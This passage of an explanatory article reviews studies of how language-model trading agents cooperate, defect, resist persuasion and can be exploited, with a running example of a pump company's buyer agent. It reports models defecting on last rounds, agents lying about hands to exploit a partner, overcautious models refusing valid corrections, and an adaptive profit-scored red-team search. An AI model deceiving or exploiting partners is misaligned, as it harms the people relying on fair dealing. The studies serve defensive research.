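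The developer can make it more expensive for a partner to take on a new identity. The agent can keep records by bank account or company registration number instead of trading name, and pay newcomers no more in advance than it would cost them to set up another identity that passes its checks. If a new registered company with a bank account costs $500, a fraudster gains nothing by creating one to steal $400. An honest newcomer loses little under this rule, since it gets larger orders once it has delivered the small ones.

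**Lasting blame.** An agent that refuses a supplier learns nothing more about it, so its suspicion never falls, even if the failures were accidents. In the earlier example, the agent stopped buying when its suspicion reached 68%. It needs a way to resume buying without risking much money, such as accepting offers of payment on delivery. If these deliveries counted as much as ordinary ones, three in a row would bring the suspicion below 47%, low enough to buy again with a check, and twelve would bring it below 6%, low enough to pay without one. They should count for less, because an exploiter has little reason to fail an order when it only gets paid for delivering.

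The log should name the party responsible for each failure and leave the cause open until someone has established it. Otherwise, an agent that behaves like Opus 4.6 in Chen's game will start checking suppliers that have done nothing wrong. Suppliers should also be able to see failures recorded against them and send evidence about the cause, which the agent can confirm with the carrier or laboratory as it would any other claim.

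## Giving the agent more time to reason

Besides giving the buyer agent more information through a partner record, a developer can let it think for longer about what it already knows. A language model normally starts its answer straight away. With extended reasoning, it first writes out intermediate steps, then answers with those steps in its context. Developers can ask for this in the prompt (chain-of-thought prompting) or use a reasoning model, which is trained to work this way.

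Extra reasoning steps could help the agent spot a trap. It might notice, for instance, that a test certificate is older than the company it names. But the extra steps could also lead it to work out that it gains more by defecting. If a supplier ships valves and invoices afterwards, an agent that compares Axelrod's payoffs will find that it gets 5 by not paying and 3 by paying.

An experiment can't distinguish these effects by measuring only a model's overall cooperation rate. As with any defence, it has to measure losses to exploiters, cooperation with cooperators and joint payoff separately.

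### Reasoning about a single move

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play a public goods game with three other players. Each player either kept its points or gave them to a shared pot, which the game doubled and divided equally among the four. A player got back only half of what it gave, but the group earned the most if everyone gave.

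GPT-4o gave its points in 96% of games when it answered directly. When it worked through five or six reasoning steps first, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking the model to reconsider its first decision had a similar effect.

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, each with and without built-in reasoning, in 100 games of each kind.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in the public goods game |
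|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

These games last one round, and the models know nothing about the other players, so a model that cooperates less does so with honest and exploitative partners alike. An exploiter would succeed against o1 in 16% of prisoner's dilemmas and against GPT-4o in 95%, but o1 would also defect against an honest partner in 84%. With Axelrod's payoffs, two copies of GPT-4o would earn an average of 2.9 points each, and two copies of o1 would earn 1.5.

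Reasoning hardly changed how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated, so it doesn't inevitably reduce cooperation. The GPT-4o experiment may also have encouraged selfishness, because GPT-4o wrote its own lists of reasoning steps and one list ended with a step to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

### Reasoning in groups that keep meeting

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. They didn't tell the models how long the game would last, only that future interactions were uncertain. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740.

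In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking a share of the pot while contributing less. GPT-4o responded by cooperating less, especially in groups with more o1 players. It therefore lost less to free-riders over time without any extended reasoning. But every player shared the same pot, so GPT-4o also withheld points from any teammates still cooperating. Groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

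In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents respond to individual free-riders. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a shared pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6. Agents could also join a group whose members rewarded or punished one another. A member could spend one token to give another member one token or to take three away. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

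| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of free-riders | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

In the three o3-mini rows, the model contributed more when it reasoned for longer, yet it earned less. The higher contributions complicate the comparison between o1-mini and GPT-4o, which suggests that reasoning makes models selfish. At high effort, contributions of 12.6 tokens should have given each agent about 47.5 tokens per round, so each agent apparently lost about 10 tokens to punishment. Rewards can't explain the loss because they only move tokens from one agent to another. The same calculation predicts GPT-4o's payoff almost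 exactly, and GPT-4o used practically no punishment.

High effort also produced many more free-riders than medium effort, so some of the punishment may have been justified. The agents would still have earned more if they had all contributed nothing and punished nobody. All seven players were copies of one model, so the experiment can't show how a reasoning agent would treat an honest stranger or a determined exploiter.

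### Reasoning when partners differ

The models in those two studies are now obsolete. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 newer and older models, including two with thinking mode both on and off. He recorded how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated and how often it did so after its partner defected. Both rates are pooled across ten social dilemmas and many kinds of partner. We can also calculate d′ if we treat the first rate as the share of honest partners the agent trusts and the second as the share of exploitative partners it trusts.

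| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 67.9% | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 11.1% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 50.1% | 6.6% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.8% | 8.8% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 50.7% | 22.8% | 0.8 |

Thinking made Haiku and Gemini slightly less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just defected. Haiku still cooperated with cooperators nearly as often as it did without thinking, while Gemini's rate fell four points. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than V3 after defection and slightly less after cooperation, so its d′ was roughly half of V3's. R1 is a separately trained model, so extra reasoning may not be the cause of this difference.

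These differences would hardly matter to the pump company. If 20% of suppliers were exploitative and the buyer agent trusted suppliers at these rates, turning on thinking would raise the company's earnings on the valve order by about $6 per supplier for Haiku and about $5 for Gemini. Affonso's rates are an imperfect guide to trade, because a partner that has just defected may be an honest one retaliating for an earlier defection.

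The choice of model mattered far more than the thinking mode. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% and 1.0% of the time in the same two cases. GPT-5 Nano would lose almost nothing to exploiters but would refuse nearly every honest partner.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found a larger improvement between generations of models. Each model played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner that was either generous or extortionate. It learned in advance whether the partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation, and after each round it saw a picture of the partner's face.

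The three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Three older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated 74.4% of the time with generous partners, although that average seems to include human players. The paper reports that they cooperated 33.4% of the time with extortionate partners, but this is probably a mistake, since it gives the same number for partners with a bad reputation and its other averages imply about 25%. Either way, the newer models cooperated more with generous partners and less with extortionate ones, as a vigilant agent should.

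The newer models were also harder to sway with signals that are easy to fake. The older models cooperated 54.6% of the time with partners whose faces showed cooperative emotions and 43.6% with those showing competitive ones, but a partner's expression made no significant overall difference to the newer models. When a partner had a bad reputation but played generously, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically defected at first and soon switched to cooperating. Some open models were less flexible. Qwen 3.5, which also reasons before answering, rarely cooperated with partners that had a bad reputation, even generous ones.

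de Melo and colleagues don't report payoffs, so their results don't show what this caution was worth. Refusing to cooperate denies an extortionate partner its larger share of the gains but may also lower the agent's own score. If the only alternative were to go without valves, the pump company might do better to accept a bad price.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two generations differ in training and size. de Melo and colleagues set the newer models' thinking to a minimum, but only in a harmony game, in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does. The models cooperated in all but one round, while the older generation had cooperated only about 60% of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training, in which case a developer can't reproduce it by giving an old model more time.

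Thinking for longer also costs money. de Melo and colleagues ran half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's games at its maximum reasoning setting and half at the next setting down. The two halves cost $1,980 and $270, or roughly $22 and $3 per 20-round game, although some of the saving came from reusing stored text. The expense matters more for small purchases, since a dollar of reasoning is trivial on a $4,000 order but not on a $20 one.

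### What suppresses defection inside a model

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) looked for the cause of cooperation inside the models. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own, such as mutual defection in a single prisoner's dilemma.

Pairs of identical models played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. When they had to answer directly, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, while the smaller Llama-3-8B almost always defected. When they reasoned step by step, Llama-3-70B defected almost every time, and the cooperation rates of the Qwen models fell to at most 22% and 15%. Reasoning cut Llama-3-70B's score from 3 points per round to about 1.

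The prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Removing that statement made little difference when the models answered directly, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos didn't repeat this test with step-by-step reasoning. When the models reasoned step by step, they may therefore have been following the prompt instead of working out the equilibrium themselves.

To see how a decision forms, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a technique called the logit lens, which estimates the answer a language model would give if it stopped after each of its layers. In Llama-3-8B, the estimate favoured defection through the first 24 of the 32 layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% by the second-to-last layer, and the final layer reduced it to 39%. They call the late rise a "cooperative override". The two larger models also showed a late rise, but the final layer reduced the probability by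 less, leaving it at 82% in Llama-3-70B and 59% in Qwen2.5-72B.

They argue that the size of this final reduction matches how the models play when they reason step by step. But this relies on reading Llama-3-70B's score as full cooperation, and by their own measure the model defected. The final probabilities better fit the models' direct answers, in which the 8B model defects and the two larger ones cooperate.

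Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could also control Llama-3-8B's decision to cooperate. They found a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a pattern across the numbers it computes, and fixed the strength of that pattern at one layer. Raising the strength from the lowest to the highest setting steadily increased the probability of cooperation from 0% to 92.5%, and the model still wrote fluent text. Adding the pattern at three layers instead gave similar control, but the text deteriorated at higher strengths.

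In these test prompts, both players had repeatedly defected, so the highest setting made the model cooperate with a partner that had always defected, which means this control does not set vigilance. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos warn that the lowest setting makes an agent more exploitative. They demonstrated the control only in the 8B model, and when they extracted the direction again from new prompts, they got a different one that barely affected the model's choice.

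The override also depended on how the moves were labelled. When the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", the three larger models' cooperation fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. A buyer agent deciding whether to pay an invoice won't see the word "Cooperate", so its score in a textbook prisoner's dilemma may not predict how it trades. Affonso labelled the moves with arbitrary letters, and de Melo and colleagues presented them as investments in a green or blue project, so their results can't depend on those two words.

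Lekeas and Stamatopoulos warn that a single agent playing the equilibrium can make cooperation collapse in a population of mixed models. When Llama-3-8B played any of the larger models, cooperation fell below 5%, although the larger models cooperated with one another in every round. But they tested only pairs, and a larger model that stops cooperating with a constant defector is protecting itself. Li and Shirado's mixed groups are better evidence of a collapse, because their members couldn't punish one free-rider without hurting everyone else. A buyer agent can stop paying one supplier and keep buying from the others, as long as it keeps separate records for each.

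### Telling the agent what to reason about

A developer can also direct the agent's reasoning by telling it to predict what its partner will do, or to consider future rounds or the joint outcome. None of these studies compares such prompts on the same model with both honest and exploitative partners, but their results suggest what effect each prompt might have.

An accurate prediction that a partner will cooperate is as useful for exploiting the partner as for cooperating with it, so prediction helps only if the agent uses it well. de Melo and colleagues asked their models before each new round how likely the partner was to cooperate. In the last round against generous partners with a good reputation and friendly expressions, GPT-5.2 put this likelihood at 0.88 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then defected in all ten games.

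Thinking about future rounds stops helping once the agent knows none are left. Affonso told models that each game would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. In de Melo and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 defected in the last round against every generous partner, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The pump company should therefore avoid telling a supplier's agent which order is the last, and should make sure its own agent doesn't cheat on that order.

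The instruction to consider the joint outcome seems the most cooperative, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models with more prosocial written reasoning cooperated more successfully. But they gave the models no goals, so this doesn't show that asking for such reasoning would have the same effect. An agent that took the instruction literally would also be easy to exploit. With Axelrod's payoffs, paying a supplier that ships nothing gives the two sides a total of 5 and refusing gives them 2, so an agent that maximised the total would keep paying.

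A developer could combine the three and guard against these failures. The buyer agent's instruction might read:

> Before paying a supplier in advance, write down what you expect it to do, using only its delivery record and documents you have confirmed. Then estimate what we would gain from later orders if this one goes well, and what we would lose if your prediction is wrong. Look for terms that benefit both sides, but do not pay a supplier you expect to cheat. If goods have arrived as ordered, pay for them, even if you expect no more orders.

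Ordinary code enforces the last rule better, by paying the invoice once the company has accepted the goods, so the agent can't reason its way out of paying. The agent's extra thinking is more useful on advance payments, where it still has to decide whether to trust the supplier.

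## Training agents to reciprocate

Most of the defences described so far leave the model unchanged. A developer can also retrain the model by reinforcement learning, in which a training program repeatedly lets the model act, scores the result and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring actions more likely. The trained model's behaviour depends heavily on which results score highly.

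### Why ordinary training makes agents greedy

In ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time, and each is rewarded with its own payoff. Suppose the buyer agent and a supplier agent play with Axelrod's payoffs and start by choosing at random. Paying earns the buyer 3 or 0, an average of 1.5, while withholding payment earns it 5 or 1, an average of 3. Training therefore makes the buyer pay less often, and the supplier cooperates less often for the same reason. As each defects more, cooperation earns the other even less, until both defect every time and get 1 each.

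An agent benefits from cooperating if its partner reciprocates, but a partner that chooses at random doesn't reciprocate. Ordinary training also treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment, so it doesn't account for how the agent's behaviour affects what the partner learns.

Language models might avoid this trap, because they start with habits of cooperation learned from human text. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tested this with small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model trained by playing itself in three games of ten rounds:

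- The prisoner's dilemma, with the moves labelled A and B.
- The game of dividing items described earlier, in which both players can see how much the other values each item.
- A new game called Trust-and-Split, in which players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. Each player sends a message, and then both say how many coins they want. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

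Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs all started above the greedy level and gradually fell to it. When dividing items, they learned to demand everything, even items they hardly valued. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

Models may also become less cooperative through training that has nothing to do with games. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds. Showing players the last 40 rounds instead of the last two reduced the raw models' cooperation by about 1 percentage point, averaged over the six games in which players simply cooperate or defect. The drop was about 8 points after training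 on example answers, and about 11 after further training on preferences or rewards.

This suggests that post-training worsens the decline reported in *The Memory Curse*. But the raw models may not have been reciprocating. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 53–54% of the time whatever the payoffs, which is close to chance.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, proposed a remedy for small neural networks, which *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* adapts to language models. It relies on the advantage of an action, meaning how much more a player earns after that action than it earns on average from the same situation. Ordinary training reinforces actions that have a positive advantage for the agent. Advantage Alignment also considers the partner's advantage:

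1. The agents play a game, and the training program records both sides' payoffs.
2. For each round, the program estimates both agents' advantages.
3. It adds up the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds, giving recent rounds more weight. A positive total means that the agent has been doing well with this partner.
4. It multiplies this total by the partner's advantage in the current round and adds the result to the agent's own advantage.
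5. If the sum is positive, it makes the agent's action more likely, and if the sum is negative, less likely.

The sum in step 4 is the credit for the agent's action in round t:

credit = Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + γ³Aₜ₋₃ + …)

Here Aₜ is the agent's advantage in round t, and Bₜ is the partner's. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly earlier rounds lose weight. The number β sets the strength of the added term, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training.

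To see how this works, suppose the buyer agent is about to place its fourth order with a supplier. We use the settings from the prisoner's dilemma experiment, a β of 0.5 and a γ of 0.9, and count only the payoff from each round. If both sides choose at random, each averages 2.25. Paying earns the buyer an average of 1.5, so A is −0.75. The supplier then averages 4, so B is +1.75. If the supplier shipped the last three orders, the buyer earned 3 on each, an advantage of 0.75, and the bracket is 0.75 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or 1.83. The credit for paying is

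−0.75 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.75 × 1.83 = +0.69

| What happened on the last three orders | Credit for paying | Credit for withholding payment |
|---|---|---|
| Any history, with ordinary training | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| The buyer paid and the supplier shipped | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| The buyer paid and the supplier shipped nothing | −5.07 | +5.07 |

Ordinary training discourages the agent from paying, no matter what the supplier has done, while Advantage Alignment encourages paying after good deliveries and strongly discourages it after fraud. With these numbers, one good delivery isn't enough to encourage paying, because the credit for it would still be −0.22. Real training also counts later payoffs and rescales them, so its numbers would differ.

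The bracket measures how well the agent has done, which can differ from how well the partner has treated it. A buyer that has just cheated an honest supplier also has a positive total, so the formula encourages it to pay next time. If the agent has been doing badly, the formula also gives it credit for harming the partner, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The researchers found that with a large β, agents could raise their credit by making their own advantages negative. They therefore chose the smallest β that reliably prevented greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in the item game and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

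### Changes for language models

Estimating an advantage requires an average payoff to compare with. Developers often train a second network to predict this average, but that has worked poorly for language models. The researchers instead ran groups of complete games from the same random seed, so every game in a group had the same hands or item values. They compared an agent's payoff from each round onward with its average payoff in the other games of the group.

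They also had the agent play half of its training games against saved earlier versions of itself, because it might otherwise learn to deal only with its own latest habits. Saving many versions takes little storage because training changes only a small set of added weights, not the original model.

The researchers then removed each component in turn. The table shows the resulting agents' average payoff per round against copies of themselves, across three training runs.

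| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Dividing items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing games in groups | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the added term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Greedy play, for comparison | 1.0 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

The added term is the only component that matters in all three games. Playing against earlier versions of the agent prevented greed in the item game, and comparing games in groups prevented it in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands and free conversation make payoffs vary more.

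### How the trained agents played

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the full method eight times and tested the resulting agents with several partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to constant defectors, as Tit for Tat does. In the item game, they cooperated well with copies of themselves, lost little to defectors and took some advantage of cooperators.

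For Trust-and-Split, the researchers trained partners with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding "greedy" agents for their own payoff and "cooperators" for the sum of both players' payoffs.

| Player | Partner | Player's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | Copy of itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
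| Cooperator | Copy of itself | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy | Copy of itself | 27.5 | 27.5 |

Cooperators earned 37.1 with the Advantage Alignment agents and greedy partners earned 30.0, so a partner does better by cooperating. The trained agents still treated cooperators worse than cooperators treated one another. They earned 44.9 this way, less than the roughly 50 they would have earned under full cooperation.

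The averages also hide failures, since two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs produced greedy agents. If those two earned 27.5 with copies of themselves, the other six averaged about 46. A developer would have to train several agents and discard the greedy ones.

In a harder test, the researchers froze a model and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new agent to earn as much as possible against it. They first froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model with no training in the game, and ran it at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to exploit it. Sometimes the agent claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this even though both hands were known. In the example shown, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner was lying. A new agent also learned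 to exploit GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, but the researchers ran that test only once.

The new agents failed to exploit the Advantage Alignment agents and learned to cooperate with them instead. This is strong evidence that the Advantage Alignment agents reciprocate within the game. But GPT-OSS-120B differs from the trained Qwen agents in more than its training, so a fairer comparison would have included the untrained Qwen model as a target.

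### How far the games resemble trade

Like the buyer agent's work, Trust-and-Split involves private information, free conversation and a temptation to lie. But the game shows both players each other's hand and claim after every round, which exposes every lie before the next decision. The pump company, by contrast, may learn only months later that its valves are faulty. Players also can't leave, change their names or cheat on an unusually large final order. The game doesn't include honest players that make mistakes, although the trained agents did resume cooperating when a partner that had defected started to cooperate again.

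Training requires the partner's payoffs as well as the agent's own. Both are easy to get in a simulation, but the pump company doesn't know its suppliers' profits and would have to guess them. Once trained, the agent no longer needs the partner's payoffs.

All the games had two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula for more players, but it still requires everyone's advantages because the added term sums over all the partners' advantages. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) tries to avoid this requirement by having an agent learn from its own reward alone and build a model of its partner.

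### Training with a mixture of partners

Ordinary training can also produce cooperation if the partners vary enough. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. It had to work out from the moves which kind of partner it faced.

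These agents learned to cooperate with one another. When the researchers told the agents who their partner was, or removed the fixed strategies, they all learned to defect. Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation in three steps. Varied partners teach an agent to adapt during a game. An adaptive agent can be pushed into accepting an unfair deal, so learning agents start to extort one another. When two extorters meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

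The buyer agent could be vulnerable to extortion if it trains only with fixed strategies. An agent trained that way adapted well to those strategies, but a new agent then learned to extort it. Training with varied partners therefore isn't enough by itself to prevent extortion, though the networks were far smaller than language models.

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) used a mixture of honest and deceptive partners with the language model Qwen3-4B. In a simplified New York, 150 agents tried to reach destinations while 100 others tried to persuade them to take routes past billboards. The researchers collected examples of good and bad behaviour, retrained both groups and repeated this ten times.

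The share of travellers that reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3%, and travellers became more willing to follow honest advice. But even in the best round, when they rejected over 90% of the deceivers' suggestions on receiving them, 70.7% of travellers passed a billboard. Sinha and colleagues attribute this mostly to delayed or indirect influence. However, their measure counts every visit to a billboard, so some travellers may have passed one by chance.

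### Training to accept good arguments as well as resist bad ones

Reciprocity is a rule for responding to what a partner does. Developers can also train how the buyer agent responds to what its partners say. The obvious method is to show the model many misleading arguments and reward it for keeping its answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes training examples of this kind that end with the model naming the persuasion technique and repeating its original, correct answer.

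A model can fit all such examples by never changing its position. In the training data, the other party is wrong whenever it disagrees, so training does not teach the model to examine the other party's claims, and no example penalises the model for rejecting a true correction.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, built examples of models rightly resisting persuasion and rightly accepting it. Two small models debated trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the model replying wrote several alternatives, and the debate branched from them. Each reply's score was the number of right answers among that reply and all the replies that followed from it. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair of alternatives. Examples of rightly resisting were more common, so they dropped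 some to balance the two kinds.

They compared this balanced training with training on only one kind of example. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Right after a misleading argument | Right after a valid correction | Average | Adopted misinformation in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% | 60.8% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% | 85.8% |
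| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% | 15.1% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% | 22.7% |

A developer who ran only the misinformation test would choose the model trained to resist, which accepted almost no valid corrections. In some training runs, that model also learned to refuse to answer questions.

The balanced models also worked better in teams. When Llama 3.1 70B debated with the weaker 8B version, the pair's accuracy depended on which model spoke first. Balanced training of the larger model mostly removed this dependence and raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

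*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin et al., 2025) compared similar training with a prompt, both on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt told the model to be cautious, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by potentially incorrect information. A user then spent three turns trying to change the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. We can calculate d′ and c from the share of valid corrections and the share of misleading arguments that the model accepted.

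| Questions | Defence | Accepted valid corrections | Accepted misleading arguments | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 98.7% | 96.7% | 0.41 | −2.04 |
| | Cautious prompt | 98.6% | 94.8% | 0.57 | −1.91 |
| | Resisting only | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.44 | +1.29 |
| | Balanced | 89.4% | 73.5% | 0.62 | −0.94 |
| Safety | None | 71.7% | 94.2% | −1.00 | −1.07 |
| | Cautious prompt | 87.3% | 81.1% | 0.26 | −1.01 |
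| | Resisting only | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.22 | +2.36 |
| | Balanced | 70.3% | 14.0% | 1.62 | +0.27 |

On knowledge questions, training the model only to resist changed its bias a great deal but barely changed its discrimination (d′). Balanced training greatly improved discrimination on safety questions but barely improved it on knowledge questions, where the model still accepted 73.5% of misleading arguments. Some acceptance rates are close to 0 or 100%, so small differences in d′ mean little.

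Safety questions may have been easier because the model could often recognise the harmful answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that their balanced 8B model changed its answer when it assigned a high probability to the alternative and a low one to its own. These two probabilities predicted about 96% of its decisions. The buyer agent can't judge a claim about a supplier's warehouse this way, so for such claims it would be better to train it to use track records, as Zhou and colleagues did.

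### Training compared with prompting

Training takes more work than writing a prompt, but not necessarily a lot of money. Each Advantage Alignment run took between 6 and 48 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. The developer also has to build the simulated partners and repeat the work for each new model. The method didn't carry over easily to Olmo 3 7B, where all three attempts with the settings used for Qwen produced malformed text.

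Training also requires access to the model's weights, which companies that rent a closed model usually don't have. They can still prompt the model to reciprocate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, an instruction to play Tit for Tat produced roughly the right behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, but not robust cooperation in the two splitting games. The rule is harder to apply there because the agent has to decide what counts as defection.

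In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well training transfers to unfamiliar deceivers. They trained two models to refuse to act on 249 invented false notices, such as demands for payment, and to follow 249 genuine ones. Each model then faced 204 deceptive messages adapted from real ones, along with genuine requests, and rated each message's credibility before acting. The last column estimates what a buyer agent with these rates would earn per supplier on the valve order, in hundreds of dollars, if 20% of suppliers were exploitative.

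| Model | Training | Carried out harmful actions | Carried out genuine requests | Buyer's estimated earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 77.5% | 97.5% | 1.6 |
| | Genuine notices only | 97.2% | 99.5% | 0.2 |
| | Genuine and false notices | 27.3% | 96.6% | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 86.8% | 97.5% | 0.9 |
| | Genuine notices only | 98.7% | 99.3% | 0.0 |
| | Genuine and false notices | 15.5% | 83.9% | 5.5 |

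Training only on resistance caused stubbornness, but training only on genuine notices made both models act on almost everything. A buyer agent trained on the company's successful orders could become gullible in the same way.

Training on both kinds of notice worked better than a prompt containing a warning and examples of misinformation. Given that prompt, the untrained Llama still carried out 56% of the harmful actions and the untrained Gemma 85%. But when Kanaan and colleagues removed the credibility rating, the trained Llama carried out 70.9% of harmful actions and the trained Gemma 43.8%, so a developer who trains a buyer agent this way should keep the rating step when deploying it. Llama's results also varied so much between runs that its improvement could be due to chance. The test used the same tools as the training, so the agent might be less careful with a new payment system.

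## Testing a defence against an opponent that adapts

Most experiments described so far test an agent against partners whose behaviour the researchers fixed in advance. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, a trained buyer faced one seller that begged, one that insulted it and one that refused nearly every offer. Against the begging seller, training raised the buyer's average reward from −0.017 to 0.695. The trained buyer can therefore resist begging, but the seller could not switch tactics when begging stopped working.

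An adaptive opponent searches for the strategy that earns it the most against a particular agent. Suppose a buyer agent resists 98 out of 100 tactics. In a test that picks tactics at random, the agent pays an exploitative supplier 2% of the time. A fraudster that tries the tactics one by one needs about 34 attempts on average to find one that works. It then uses that tactic every time, and the wrongful trust rate from then on is 100%.

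Making new identities expensive slows the search but may not stop it. If every attempt requires a new company that costs $500 to set up, the search costs about $17,000, which the fraudster recovers after taking $4,000 from the agent five times. The fraudster could also rent the same model and practise in private, but would have to guess the buyer agent's instructions.

Opponents can adapt during a negotiation too. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model list five strategies at every turn and choose the one it expects to earn the most, given its past dealings with the opponent.

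### An opponent scored only by its profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, built an opponent that searches across many games. GPT-5.2 played the opponent, and six models took turns as the target. Each search ran as follows:

1. The opponent starts with a plain prompt that describes the game and tells it to maximise its own payoff.
2. The search program writes three variants of each prompt it has kept.
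3. Each variant plays several games against the target, and the program averages the opponent's profit.
4. The program keeps the four most profitable variants and returns to step 2, for five rounds in all.

A search therefore tries about 60 prompts. The researchers supplied no list of attacks and no judge to decide what counts as deception, so the program keeps any behaviour that raises the score. They then ran 20 new games with the original prompt and 20 with the best prompt from the search, because the best of 60 probably scored well partly by luck.

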